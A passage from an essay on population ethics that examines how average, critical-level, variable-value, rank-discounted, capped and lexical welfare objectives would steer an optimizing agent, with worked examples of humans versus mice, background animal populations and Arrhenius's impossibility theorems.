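But geometrism gives the most weight to the best-off people. Greaves gives the example of Jim, at level 100, and Bob, at level 20. If r is 1.105, their combined value is 118.1. Moving 40 units from Jim to Bob would put both at 60 and lower the value to 114.3. Putting both at 61 would raise total welfare and remove the inequality, but the value would still fall, to 116.2. Geometrism therefore violates the levelling premise of the mere-addition argument, and Greaves finds the violation unacceptable.

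An optimizer would deliberately create inequality between people who differ only in their places in the order. With 100 units, the logarithmic curve and the same r, the best plan is to create 15 people and divide the resources in proportion to their weights. The person at the top gets 12.2 units and a welfare level of 2.5, while the person at the bottom gets 3.0 units and a level of 1.1.

Sider doesn't advocate geometrism. He points out that it has extreme results about distribution, and that the hermit problem returns when someone creates two hermits, because the welfare of the ancient Egyptians affects how much weight each hermit gets relative to the other. Geometrism shows that a view can count every added life worth living as an improvement and still avoid the repugnant conclusion, but few people would accept how this version does so.

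### Starting with the worst off

Asheim and Zuber reverse the order. Their rank-discounted utilitarianism gives the greatest weight to the worst-off person and less to each person above. In its simplest form, with welfare levels w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, from lowest to highest, and β between 0 and 1,

Value = β × w₁ + β² × w₂ + β³ × w₃ + …

The ranking can also include a critical level and a curve that gives extra weight to gains at low welfare levels. As β approaches 1, the ranking approaches the total view, or a critical-level view if the critical level is above zero. As β approaches 0, it depends almost entirely on the welfare of the worst-off person.

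When everyone is equally well off, the weights add up to β × (1 − β^N)/(1 − β), which has a ceiling. If β is 0.905, the ranking of equal populations is the same as under Ng's formula with K at 10. An agent with 100 units again creates 13 people and has no reason to make them unequal. For a particular family of welfare curves, Asheim and Zuber show that the best population is smaller than on the corresponding critical-level view.

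Rank-discounting avoids some of the average view's worst results. It never counts adding a life not worth living as an improvement, and it avoids the reverse repugnant conclusion, on which a population of one person is better than a population of any number of people who are slightly worse off. Asheim and Zuber, in *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics*, present it as a middle way between letting a single worst-off person decide everything and letting a large enough number of better-off people do so.

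Adding a barely worthwhile life can still make things worse, because it lowers the weight given to everyone better off. With β at 0.905, one person at level 100 has a value of 90.5, and adding someone at level 1 reduces this to about 82.8. For the same reason, the agent doesn't add mice to raise the count with few resources. With O'Brien's figures, it creates 1,000 humans and no mice until β is close enough to 1 to correspond to a K of about 160,000. Above that, it creates only mice.

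Spears and Stefánsson apply their test to this view too. Even if only the 182 million best-off people alive today are better off than the professor, and only by a hundredth of a percent, adding the professor makes things worse unless β is greater than 0.99999995. At that value of β, 1,025,864 people at level 0.01 are better than 100 people at level 100, compared with just over a million on the total view.

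### Capping what total welfare can add

The economist Tyler Cowen and Temkin have considered limiting the value of total welfare. *Resolving The Repugnant Conclusion* (Cowen 2001) describes the idea as treating welfare as one of several values, which can add only so much to a society's overall value. Once welfare reaches that limit, a larger population can't make up for a loss of justice or beauty, for example.

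The other values are essential, because maximizing a score that rises with total welfare but levels off towards a limit still means maximizing total welfare. Suppose the score is 1 − e^(−T/100,000), where T is total welfare. A thousand humans score 0.63 and 24 million mice score almost exactly 1, so the agent creates the mice. If the objective also adds 0.5 for a world with human culture, the humans score 1.13 and the agent creates them instead. If welfare were counted without a limit, the bonus for culture would have to be worth more than 14.9 million units of welfare to change the result. A hard cap at 100,000 would make the two worlds tie on welfare, so even the smallest bonus would decide between them.

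Cowen no longer finds capped welfare convincing. One of his objections is that extra happy lives would eventually be worth nothing, or almost nothing. Another is that if astronomers discovered enough people on other planets, the value of everyone on Earth would shrink towards zero. He prefers to set a limit, however large, on the size of the populations being compared, and to count every extra life within it. This wouldn't exclude the mice, because the agent can create them.

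## How animals that already exist change what average and variable-value objectives select

In an empty world, an agent that maximizes average welfare creates one very well-off being. But in the real world, a huge number of animals have already lived and died, and their lives count toward the average whatever the agent does. Tarsney and Thomas prove that if this background population is large enough, average and variable-value views rank the agent's options almost exactly as a critical-level view would. If the background average is close to zero, that critical-level view is nearly the total view, and the agent goes back to preferring mice to humans.

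### Averaging over a large background

Suppose M lives exist whatever the agent does, with an average welfare of c, and the agent adds n lives with an average of w. The overall average is then

(M × c + n × w) / (M + n) = c + n × (w − c) / (M + n)

The agent can't change c, so it maximizes the fraction on the right. If M is far larger than n, M + n is nearly the same for every option, so the agent in effect maximizes n × (w − c). This is the critical-level formula, with the background average as the critical level.

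The effect appears even when the background population is quite small. Suppose an agent has 100 units of resources, people have the logarithmic welfare curve, and every background life is neutral.

| Background lives | People the agent adds | Their welfare level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 12 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 28 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 37 | 1.0 |

With 10,000 neutral lives, everyone above zero raises the average, so the agent adds 37 people, exactly as a total-welfare optimizer would.

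Now suppose the background is 10^18 small animals with an average welfare of 0.1. By O'Brien's figures, the agent can use its food to add either 1,000 humans at level 100 or 24 million mice at level 0.625. The humans would raise the average by about 99,900 ÷ 10^18, and the mice would raise it by about 12.6 million ÷ 10^18. The second increase is about 126 times as large, so the agent creates the mice.

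This table shows the overall average after each addition, for backgrounds of different sizes.

| Background lives at average 0.1 | After adding humans | After adding mice | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.625 | Humans |
| 1,000 | 50.05 | 0.625 | Humans |
| 100,000 | 1.09 | 0.623 | Humans |
| 1 million | 0.20 | 0.604 | Mice |

Tarsney and Thomas give a formula for how large the background has to be. Let V be the value of an added population on the critical-level view and n its size. If X has a higher V than Y, the average view also prefers adding X whenever

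M > (n of X × V of Y − n of Y × V of X) / (V of X − V of Y)

Here the background would have to be about 191,000 animals, or one for every 126 mice the agent could feed. If the agent had a thousand times as much food, the background would have to be a thousand times larger. Mixing the two species never helps, because any mixture gives an average between those of the two pure populations.

The average welfare of the background population matters as well as its size. If that average were above about 0.621, the agent would choose the humans, for the same reason that it would with a critical level above 0.621. If the average were near zero, the agent would choose the mice by a factor of almost 150, as it would on the total view.

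### Which views behave like which

The same thing happens to variable-value views whose function f has a ceiling. A large background population brings f so close to its ceiling that a few more lives hardly change it, so only the average still matters. Other views come to resemble different additive views.

| View | What it resembles with a large background |
|---|---|
| Average view | Critical-level view, with the level at the background average |
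| Variable-value views with a ceiling | The same critical-level view |
| Total or average welfare minus a penalty for inequality | A form of prioritarianism that depends on how welfare is spread in the background |
| Rank-discounting with weights that level off above zero | Total view, if no added life is worse than the worst background life |
| Asheim and Zuber's rank-discounting | Leximin, with the critical level at the best background life |

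No single formula gives the necessary size for variable-value views, because an author can choose an f that rises slowly for as long as she likes. But Tarsney and Thomas also prove that if the total view and the average view both prefer one population to another, so does every view that multiplies average welfare by such an f. With the 10^18 animals included, the mice give both the higher total and the higher average, so an author who uses the formula with K gets mice whatever K she picks, although a K of 10 gave her a thousand humans and no mice when the animals were left out.

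Asheim and Zuber's view is the exception. Under leximin, any benefit to the worst-off outweighs any loss to people who are better off. Given enough background lives, including some better than a good human life, Asheim and Zuber's view ranks adding the thousand humans above adding the mice, but ranks adding nobody above both. Adding a person can make things worse even when the background population is small. If β is 0.905 and a hundred people live at level 100, adding someone at level 99.9 makes things worse because it lowers everyone else's weight. Tarsney and Thomas write that one such result "seems crazy to us".

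### How many animals have already lived

Tarsney and Thomas start with 10^11 wild mammals alive at any time and assume that a tenth of them die each year, a rate they think is far too low for most species. Over the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out, this gives 6.6 × 10^17 mammals. If all vertebrates have welfare, the same calculation with 10^13 alive at any time over 500 million years gives 5 × 10^20 animals. Both totals far exceed the roughly 10^11 humans who have ever lived.

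Tarsney and Thomas are much less sure about the animals' welfare. Most small animals live briefly and many die in infancy, so their average welfare is probably close to zero. Tarsney and Thomas find it plausible that the average is slightly negative, at least if welfare consists of pleasure and pain.

A negative average would make the average view more extreme than the total view. Suppose the background average is −0.001. A being with a neutral life then counts as +0.001. If it needed only a billionth of the food a mouse needs, it would score a million per unit of food, compared with 0.626 for a mouse. The agent would fill the world with the smallest beings that count as having welfare, even if their lives were slightly bad. On the total view, such beings would add nothing or make things worse.

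The background population remains large even if simple animals count as less than one individual each. The philosopher Shelly Kagan has suggested a weight of about a fiftieth for a mouse. Tarsney and Thomas calculate that this still leaves a background population of mammals of around 10^16, and that weighting by both lifespan and the number of neurons in the cortex leaves around 10^13, a thousand times the present human population.

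The weights affect the new animals more than the existing ones. If each mouse counts as a fiftieth of an individual, 24 million mice count as 480,000 individuals and still outweigh the humans by about 2.5 to 1 when the background average is 0.1. Weighting by cortical neurons makes each mouse count as 1/2,875 of a human, and the humans then easily outweigh the mice. But O'Brien's figures already reduce a mouse's welfare for its narrower range and shorter life, so these weights discount the mouse a second time.

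How large the background needs to be also depends on how much is at stake. Tarsney and Thomas imagine ten billion people at level 1 who could make some sacrifice to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Without the catastrophe, 10^17 future people will live at level 2. The background is neutral, and the catastrophe currently has an even chance of happening. For a one-in-a-billion reduction in that chance, the average view would have each person give up the following amounts:

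| Background lives | Welfare worth giving up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000000002 |
| 10^13 | 0.000004 |
| 10^20 | 0.02 |

The last figure matches the critical-level view. In the middle row, the background is much larger than the present generation but much smaller than the future one. Survival then matters far more under the average view than it would with no background, but still only a five-thousandth as much as under the critical-level view.

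### Repugnant addition

On the average view, ten billion lives at level 100 are better than two trillion at level 1 if nobody else exists. But if either group joins 10^18 neutral lives, the smaller raises the average by about one millionth and the larger by about two millionths.

Tarsney and Thomas use the term "repugnant addition" for the result that, for any population of excellent lives, there is some background population to which it would be better to add a larger population of barely worthwhile lives instead. In *Repugnant Conclusions* (2021), Dean Spears and Mark Budolfson had already pointed out that the usual definitions of the repugnant conclusion leave out cases with an unaffected group of people. They argue that this exclusion has nothing to do with what makes the conclusion repugnant, and that many views thought to avoid the conclusion don't avoid every instance of it.

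A background population with a high average causes the opposite problem. Suppose 10^18 lives have an average of 10. Ten people at level −100 fall short of that average by a total of 1,100 units, while 200 people at level 1 fall short by 1,800. On the average view, adding the ten lives of suffering is therefore better than adding the 200 lives worth living. An additive view with a fixed critical level leads to either the repugnant conclusion or a strong form of the sadistic conclusion. The average view and variable-value views lead to both repugnant and sadistic additions, depending on the background.

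When existing lives are bad enough, an agent maximizing average welfare can prefer adding miserable people to adding happy ones. If the average is −200, ten people at level 100 exceed it by a combined 3,000 units and 31 people at −100 exceed it by a combined 3,100, so the agent would add the 31 miserable people.

Tarsney and Thomas find repugnant and sadistic addition nearly as counterintuitive as the original conclusions, but they don't treat their results mainly as a reason to reject average and variable-value views. But for someone designing an objective, the main reason to choose an average was to avoid vast populations of lives with very little welfare.

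### If only humans count

Leaving animals out of the calculation doesn't help variable-value views avoid the problem much if humanity has a long and good future, as the professor example from Spears and Stefánsson shows.

They borrow the method from the economist Matthew Rabin, who studied attitudes to gambles. On the standard theory of rational choice, someone who always turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105 must also turn down an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning any sum at all. Likewise, a variable-value view on which adding one professor is good must give very great weight to the number of lives when billions are at stake.

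One formula they test multiplies average welfare by N^α, where N is the population size and α ranges from 0 (the average view) to 1 (the total view). Suppose two trillion people will ever live and their average welfare is γ times the professor's. Adding her then improves the outcome only if α is at least about 1 − 1/γ.

| Average welfare compared with the professor's | Lowest α | Lives at 0.1 that outweigh 1,000 lives at 100 |
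|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.67 | 31.7 million |
| 5 times | 0.80 | 5.6 million |
| Total view | 1 | 1 million |

Spears and Stefánsson think that anyone who rejects the total view because of the repugnant conclusion should find these trade-offs repugnant too. The formula is easy to criticize, because N^α has no upper limit and so implies the full repugnant conclusion for any α above zero. Their more general argument, which covers views with an upper limit, is stronger, but they acknowledge that it depends on what the future is like. If future people are on average only twice as well off as the professor, it shows that ten trillion lives at any positive level are better than ten billion lives at twice that level, which many people would accept.

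Counting animals resolves the professor's case but doesn't fix the objective. Even if ten trillion people live ten times as well as she does, including 6.6 × 10^17 neutral mammals brings the average down to only about 0.00015 on a scale where her level is 1. Adding her then raises the average, so the test sets no minimum for α or K. But the mammals also make the views with a ceiling behave like the total view in choices that affect few enough lives compared with this background population.

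### An agent that can change the background

The convergence results hold the background population fixed. That is reasonable when someone is deciding whether to have a child, but a powerful optimizer could sterilize, feed or replace wild animals. Formally, the background is the smallest number of lives at each welfare level across all available options. Tarsney and Thomas note in the 2020 version of their paper that when a choice is more consequential, less of the population belongs to the background.

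Controlling living animals barely changes the size of the background, however, because by the estimates above, 6.6 million mammals have already lived for every one alive now. Even if an agent could rearrange every habitat on Earth, past animals would still almost entirely determine the average. The agent would therefore treat future animals roughly as a critical-level agent would. It would prevent the lives of any species that fared worse than the background average. It would have no objection in itself to a species whose lives were exactly at the average, but would still give that species' food to well-kept mice.

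The agent can't change past lives, but it can create enough new lives to outnumber them. Suppose again that there are 10,000 neutral background lives and people have the logarithmic welfare curve, but the agent has more resources.

| Resources | Average view with background | Total view |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 people at 1.0 | 37 people at 1.0 |
| 1 million | about 26,400 people at 3.6 | 368,000 people at 1.0 |
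| 1 trillion | about 147,000 people at 15.7 | 368 billion people at 1.0 |

Once the newcomers greatly outnumber the background animals, adding more mostly makes the others poorer, so the agent spends its extra resources on making everyone better off. Mice also lose their advantage once they outnumber the background animals by more than 126 to 1.

An agent limited to Earth might or might not reach that point. Over 80 years, the food of ten billion humans could support 240 trillion mice, so over the next billion years it could support about 3 × 10^21 mice. For the average view to prefer the mice to humans, the background population must exceed about 2.4 × 10^19 lives if its average welfare is 0.1. Past vertebrates are numerous enough, but past mammals alone are not, so the choice between humans and mice could depend on whether prehistoric fish were sentient.

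An agent that spread through space could create far more lives than Earth has ever had. But Tarsney and Thomas estimate that the universe is at least 100 times larger than the part anyone from Earth could ever reach. If life is common, most of it is permanently beyond the agent's influence, and the background may be larger than any population the agent could create. Nobody knows the background's average welfare. If distant civilizations were full of humans at level 100, the agent would have no reason to add more humans at that level and a strong reason not to add mice. If they were full of mice at level 0.625, the agent would prefer to add humans.

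Other agents could exploit this dependence on background populations. Tarsney and Thomas imagine average utilitarians in the Milky Way and total utilitarians in the Andromeda galaxy, who can only exchange messages. The Andromedans create an astronomical number of small animals with bland lives and send proof that they exist. The average utilitarians now have to count a huge background population whose average welfare is close to zero, so they start maximizing total welfare in their own galaxy. This strategy would not work on agents with additive objectives.

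### Should lives long past matter?

Sider's hermit, whose value depended on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, illustrates a common objection to the average view. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears, 2023) traces the objection to Jeff McMahan in 1981, before Parfit made the Egyptians its standard example.

In a review essay that year, McMahan imagined 10,000 people at level 1 and a choice between adding 100,000 people at level 5 or 1,000 at level 50. The average would be 4.64 with the larger group and 5.45 with the smaller, so the average view favours the smaller group. He then supposed that someone discovers records of a million earlier people who also lived at level 1. The averages become 1.36 and 1.05, so the view now favours the larger group, although nothing about the people alive now or either new group has changed.

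Once animals count, the welfare of the ancient Egyptians barely affects the average. Raising the lifetime welfare of every human who has ever lived by 100 units would raise the average of 6.6 × 10^17 mammals by only about 0.000015. The average depends almost entirely on how well the animals lived. If their average turned out to be 0.7 instead of 0.1, the agent choosing between O'Brien's mice and humans would switch to humans. Letting the choice depend on how well past animals lived seems no easier to accept than letting it depend on ancient Egypt.

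A defender of averages could tell the agent to count only lives it can still affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that this gives up the aim of making the world as a whole better, and can make an agent work against itself. Suppose it must first create either a person at level 0, who will be gone before its next choice, or a person at level −1, who will still be alive. It will then choose between adding three people at level 5 and adding one at level 6. If it created the person at level 0, it will add the one at level 6, because it ignores past lives. If it created the person at level −1, it will add the three at level 5, because that gives an average of 3.5 instead of 2.5.

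Looking ahead, the agent compares an average of 3 (levels 0 and 6) with one of 3.5 (levels −1, 5, 5 and 5), and creates the person at −1. An agent that could commit to a plan would instead create the person at level 0 and then the three at level 5, for a higher average of 3.75.

They also reply that the future has a large background population too. Most human decisions will barely affect the 10^14 or more wild vertebrates that will live over the next century. This is convincing when a charity is choosing between projects, but not when an optimizer could prevent those animals from being born. If past lives don't count and the optimizer controls all future ones, it is close to starting from an empty world, and once again has a reason to create one very well-off being.

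Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, proposes a different way to leave out the Egyptians. It groups lives by the period in which they begin, such as a year, and adds up the average lifetime welfare of each group. Ancient lives then have no effect on whether a birth today improves the world. Grill accepts that the value of a future life still depends on its contemporaries, and doesn't find this implausible. If the population in 2207 turned out twice as large as expected, a benefit to one person born that year might well be worth half as much.

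Tarsney and colleagues reply that being born in the same year is not enough to make one life relevant to another. A woman in ancient Mesoamerica had no more reason than we do to consider the Egyptians before having a child. Nor should parents today delay having a child to avoid a year when vast numbers of cicadas hatch. It is less strange to care about other people's lives in some ways, such as whether a child will be much worse off than others in her community.

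They also show that Grill's view can favour a change that makes everyone worse off. Suppose two people born in the first period have levels 10 and 6, and one born in the second has level 2. The averages are 8 and 2, for a sum of 10. If the person at level 6 is born in the second period instead and everyone loses one unit, the averages are 9 and 3, for a sum of 12.

An optimizer following Grill's view would have a strong reason to get rid of wild animals. By Tarsney and Thomas's figures, at least 10^12 wild vertebrates are born each year. If their average welfare is 0.1, adding 3 trillion happy mice would raise the year's average to about 0.49. If the optimizer first sterilized the wild animals and then created one human at level 100, the year's average would be 100. On the ordinary average view, sterilizing them would barely raise the average, because their dead ancestors would still count.

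## Whether any objective avoids every extreme

The total, critical-level, average and variable-value views each select something extreme in some circumstances, and a series of theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius limits the hope of finding a better formula. In each, he proves that no complete ranking of populations can satisfy a set of conditions that seem hard to deny. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, Arrhenius (2000) proved that any ranking based on welfare alone that meets three reasonable conditions implies at least one of three bad conclusions. The first two are the repugnant and sadistic conclusions. The third, which Sider's geometrism implies, is that for any perfectly equal population with good lives, a population of the same size with less welfare and more inequality can be better.

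### Four conditions that conflict

Eckersley sets out the simplest of the theorems, which has four conditions:

1. Quality: some perfectly equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as every population with very low positive welfare.
2. Dominance addition: making everyone better off and adding lives worth living does not make a population worse.
3. Inequality aversion: if enough badly off people live alongside a well-off group, it would be at least as good for everyone to live at a level slightly above that of the badly off.
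4. Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, and one is perfectly equal and has everyone better off than anyone in the other, it is better.

Suppose the population that satisfies the quality condition has ten lives at level 100. Dominance addition implies that raising those ten to 101 and adding a crowd at level 1 makes the outcome no worse. If the crowd is large enough, inequality aversion implies that it would be at least as good for everyone to live at level 2. Egalitarian dominance implies that it would be better still for everyone to live at level 3. So a vast population at level 3 is better than the original ten lives, which contradicts the quality condition.

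The steps resemble Huemer's three worlds but need a weaker premise. Huemer assumed that levelling is an improvement whenever it raises the total. Inequality aversion requires only that levelling be an improvement when enough people are badly off, so even a ranking that involves no adding up of welfare can satisfy it.

The total view violates the quality condition, and geometrism violates inequality aversion. Average views, critical-level views with a positive level, variable-value views with a ceiling, and Asheim and Zuber's rank-discounting all violate dominance addition.

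The conflict remains even if we accept the repugnant conclusion. In *The impossibility of a satisfactory population ethics*, Arrhenius (2011) replaces the requirement to avoid that conclusion with a weaker, more convincing one and still derives a contradiction. In *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, Thomas gives shorter proofs of the theorems and corrects an apparent problem in the sixth theorem, which Arrhenius favours.

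The proofs are only as persuasive as their conditions. Simon Knutsson considers all of the theorems "non-issues" because they require a satisfactory theory to favour tradeoffs that he thinks it should reject. Someone who rejects a condition still has to accept what follows from rejecting it. Knutsson also suspects that people who publish on population ethics tend to be those who find it unsolved. That may explain some of the field's pessimism, but it doesn't affect whether the proofs are valid.

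### Adding to a population that already exists

Budolfson and Spears claim that no plausible theory avoids the repugnant conclusion. They base this claim on cases like Tarsney and Thomas's repugnant additions, where the new lives join people whom the choice does not affect.

In their most striking case, the average view does worse than the total view. Suppose 1,000 people live at level −100, and an agent can add either ten people at level 100 or 1,000 people at level zero. Adding the ten would raise the average to about −98, while adding the 1,000 would raise it to −50. The average view therefore favours adding the 1,000, whose lives are not good overall, while the total view favours adding the ten.

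Their general argument does not depend on averaging. It uses a property they call convergence in equivalence, which means that adding enough lives at one level to any population makes the whole about as good as a population of the same size with everyone at that level. Total, average and variable-value views all have this property. Adding a fixed number of excellent lives to a large, miserable population may not make it good overall, but adding enough lives at level 0.01 will make it about as good as a world where everyone lives at 0.01. If a world that is good overall is better than one that is bad overall, then adding the barely worthwhile lives is better than adding the excellent ones. This holds even if some terrible lives are added too, as long as there are enough barely worthwhile ones, so these views also imply a version of the very repugnant conclusion.

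Critical-level views are a partial exception. Budolfson and Spears include them in the general claim, but explain in a note that their proof covers these views only if zero is redefined as the critical level. With the usual zero and a critical level of 10, adding lives at level 0.01 makes things worse, whoever else exists.

Sakamoto (2022), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, objects that these cases are not necessarily counterintuitive in the way Parfit's is, and that the proof relies on assumptions that many acceptable rankings don't satisfy. The first objection has some force. In Parfit's case, Z is preferred because many small goods add up to a large one, whereas in the example above, the neutral lives are preferred because they dilute other people's misery. Dilution is a different fault, though not obviously a smaller one, and it is more relevant to a real-world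 agent, because such an agent always adds to an existing population.

Pivato reports in *Rank-additive Population Axiology* that Cowen thinks the problem keeps returning because something valuable becomes minuscule along one dimension while growing huge along another. The same happens in the St Petersburg paradox, where a gamble has infinite expected value because ever larger prizes make up for ever smaller probabilities. Budolfson and Spears similarly suspect that any plausible theory allows large tradeoffs between quantity and quality, and that these tradeoffs are what people find repugnant.

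In 2021 Stéphane Zuber and 28 other economists and philosophers published a joint statement that a theory of population ethics need not avoid the repugnant conclusion to be adequate. The signatories did not agree on which theory is true. They include Tännsjö, who accepts the conclusion, and Asheim, who helped develop rank-discounting to escape it. Their statement removes one reason to reject the total view, but it gives no reason to build a total-welfare optimizer.

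### A formula that avoids both conclusions

Sakamoto describes a ranking that avoids both the repugnant and sadistic conclusions. It also treats everyone alike, counts any gain that harms nobody as an improvement, and never counts a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one as a loss. In a simplified form, it is

Value = f(total welfare) + geometric mean of the welfare levels

Here f rises with total welfare but has an upper limit. The geometric mean of n levels is the nth root of their product, and Sakamoto sets it to zero if anyone's welfare is zero or below. (The full version also lets extra welfare count for less the better off a person is.)

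The repugnant conclusion does not follow, because even an enormous number of lives at level 0.01 can add no more than the ceiling of f plus 0.01. The sadistic conclusion does not follow either. Adding people with negative welfare reduces the total and sets the geometric mean to zero, so adding people with positive welfare is always better.

What an agent would build depends on f. One function that fits is 10 × arctan(T/10), where T is total welfare. It levels off at about 15.7. With the logarithmic welfare curve, the best populations are:

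| Resources | People | Welfare level |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21 | 1.6 |
| 1 million | 8 | 11.7 |
| 1 trillion | 4 | 26.2 |

A richer agent creates fewer people. Once f is near its ceiling, creating more people adds almost nothing, but the geometric mean can keep rising. The geometric mean equals the average when everyone is equally well off.

The ranking gives up a condition about neutral lives, since adding one person at level zero can make a population worse in a way that no gain to the others could offset. With this f, a trillion people at level 100 have a value of 115.7. Adding one person at level zero lowers the value to 15.7, which is less than that of one person alone at level 9. Sakamoto gives a similar example of a "galactic utopia" and calls such results unacceptable. An optimizer would do almost anything to prevent that one neutral life, but raising it to level 0.001 would restore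 nearly all the lost value, because one very low number hardly affects the geometric mean of a trillion high ones.

Sakamoto's formula does even worse once existing animals are counted. If a single life in all of history was neutral or bad, the geometric mean is zero whatever the agent does, which leaves only f(total welfare), and that ranks options exactly as the total view does. The average view ranks O'Brien's mice above humans only with a background of about 191,000 animals, whereas Sakamoto's formula does so with a single existing mouse whose life was neutral or bad.

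He also describes two other rankings that satisfy many of the usual conditions. The first minimizes the badness of lives at or below zero and uses good lives only to break ties. If every new population carried some risk of a bad life, an agent that minimized expected badness would create nobody. The second always ranks the smaller population higher, so it places one person in torment above two in bliss. Sakamoto presents it as an obviously unacceptable ranking that still passes the tests.

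Another of his theorems explains why the earlier objectives fall into two groups. It covers continuous rankings that favour equality, count every gain as an improvement, and allow at least one case in which adding a life makes no difference. Under any such ranking, either enough lives at some fixed level are better than any other population, as on critical-level views, or adding the better of two groups can be worse than adding the other, as on the average view.

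### Lexical views

Parfit defends a view on which small goods never add up to great ones, without limiting how much value extra lives can add. On this view, the value added by each extra life worth living never diminishes, yet no number of drab lives would be better than many excellent ones. He concedes that ordinary numbers can't represent this, since a sum that grows without limit eventually exceeds any fixed amount, but he doesn't think value has to work like a number.

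Nebel (2022), in *Totalism without Repugnance*, uses two numbers for each life instead of one. The first measures important goods, perhaps knowledge, virtue and friendship, and the second measures trivial ones, such as mild sensory pleasures. The simplest version adds up each kind separately and compares the trivial totals only if the important totals are equal. If a human life contains one unit of important goods and a mouse life contains none, then one human life is better than any number of mouse lives.

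As with Cato and Ishida's humans-first ordering, the lower-priority goods would almost never affect an optimizer's choice. In Budolfson and Spears's example, the optimizer would let everyone else go from comfortable lives of muzak and potatoes to lifelong intestinal pain to give a well-off person one more minute of opera.

The agent still maximizes a total, so it looks for the way to produce important goods with the fewest resources. If these goods could come in tiny amounts, it might create a huge population in which each person has barely any of them. Nebel replies that some may be all-or-nothing, such as whether a life is autonomous or meaningful, and that others may require a combination of goods that only a fairly good life could contain. This makes the ranking more plausible, but an optimizer would still aim for the minimum that qualifies. If a life on half the usual food could just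 qualify, the agent would create 2,000 such lives instead of 1,000 richer ones.

Nebel rejects the simplest version as too extreme. On a more moderate version, ten billion excellent lives are better than any number of mediocre ones, but one excellent life is not. This version fails if every pair of populations can be compared and the value of adding a life doesn't depend on who else exists. Some number of mediocre lives, say a million, would then be at least as good as one excellent life. Two million would be at least as good as two, three million as three, and so on, until ten thousand trillion would be at least as good as ten billion.

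He therefore allows some populations to be incomparable, though he notes that he now doubts this is possible. On his lexical-threshold view, a large enough advantage in important goods outweighs any loss of trivial ones, but a smaller advantage outweighs only a proportionately small loss.

For example, the threshold could be ten units of important goods, with an advantage of exactly ten outweighing a loss of up to 1,000 trivial units. With 24 million units of food, the agent could create 1,000 humans, or 990 humans and 240,000 mice. The first option has ten more units of important goods, which does not exceed the threshold, and 150,000 fewer trivial units, which is too large a loss for that advantage to outweigh, so neither option is better. But 1,000 humans are better than 989 humans and any number of mice, because an advantage of eleven units exceeds the threshold. So no option beats a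 population of between 990 and 1,000 humans with mice eating the rest of the food. An author who wanted both species might be quite happy with any of these populations.

Much then depends on where important goods begin. Parfit imagines people who stop developing at 12, others who stop at 11, and so on down to babies. It is hard to believe that the best lives at one age are lexically better than the best lives at the next. He suggests that neighbouring lives are only imprecisely comparable, and that adult lives can be lexically better than babies' lives even if no single step makes a lexical difference. Nebel adds that the boundary may be vague, as it is for many things that matter morally, such as informed consent. Broome argues in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy* that some arguments from a continuum are invalid, including one that Parfit discusses. A series of losses need not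 reach the bottom if the losses keep shrinking. For example, someone who starts at 100 and loses 10, then 5, then 2.5, and so on never falls below 80.

These replies help a philosopher more than a programmer, because a philosopher can leave the boundary vague. An agent needs some test for whether a mind has important goods, and it will look for the mind that passes using the fewest resources. If the test is slightly wrong, the agent could fill the world with beings that narrowly lack what the programmer cared about.

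Risk causes a further problem, which Nebel takes from Huemer. On the simplest lexical view, any chance of an important good, however small, takes priority over guaranteed trivial benefits to any number of people. An optimizer might therefore devote all its resources to one-in-a-trillion chances of producing a genius. Nebel applies his thresholds to expected amounts instead. A 1 percent chance of 500 units of an important good then counts as five units, which is below the threshold of ten, so the agent may choose the trivial benefits. But it may also choose the tiny chance, however many people would otherwise benefit, and Nebel acknowledges that this can seem too permissive.

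### Combining several theories

If every theory has a serious fault, an author might avoid committing to one by giving each a probability and having the agent maximize expected value across them. Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord argued in 2017 that total or critical-level views then tend to dominate the decision when populations are large, even if the author thinks they are probably false.

Suppose she is 99 percent confident in the average view and gives the total view the other 1 percent. She compares them by treating a one-unit rise in everyone's welfare, in a world of ten billion people, as equally valuable on both views. The agent can create ten billion humans at level 100 or 240 trillion mice at level 0.625. The humans are better by about 1 trillion units on the average view, and the mice are better by 149 trillion on the total view. Weighted by her confidence in each view, the mice's advantage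 is about 1.5 trillion units and the humans' is about 1 trillion, so the mice are the better choice overall. With a thousand times as much food, the mice's advantage on the total view would be a thousand times larger, while the humans' advantage on the average view would not grow. A probability of one in 150,000 for the total view would then be enough to make the mice the better choice.

Mixing the total view with critical-level views has a milder effect. If she divides her confidence equally between the total view and a critical level of 10, the expected value is the same as under a critical level of 5, and the agent creates the humans.

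The result also depends on the scale. If she instead gave each theory the same distance between its best and worst option, the 99 percent would determine the result and the agent would create humans. There is no agreed way to choose the scale. Eckersley notes that more elaborate methods, such as an imaginary parliament in which theories vote, also face some version of this problem.

### When no option is best

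Eckersley proposes that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a complete ranking of options. They could instead use a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs of options unranked, or an uncertain ordering, which gives a probability that one option is better than the other.

Neither a partial ordering nor an uncertain ordering removes the conflict between the four conditions, but both let the agent treat it as uncertainty. Eckersley proves that a partial ordering must leave at least two of the comparisons in such a conflict unranked. If only one were unranked, the others would form a chain, and transitivity would rank the remaining one. For an uncertain ordering, the minimum doubt depends on the number of comparisons. At least one of the four must be false, so their probabilities of being false add up to at least 1, and at least one comparison must have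 a 25 percent or greater chance of being false.

The agent still has to decide what to do when no option is best. Eckersley lists several imperfect possibilities, including doing nothing, asking a human, choosing at random, searching for a clearly better option, and treating the unranked options as equally good.

The danger depends on which options are unranked. Choosing among them at random would be harmless in the example with at least 990 humans. But when critical levels ranged from 0 to 1, the unranked options included both 1,000 humans and 24 million mice, so a random choice could produce a world without people. Searching longer might find an option that is better on every theory, but the agent would also encounter more options that the author never considered.

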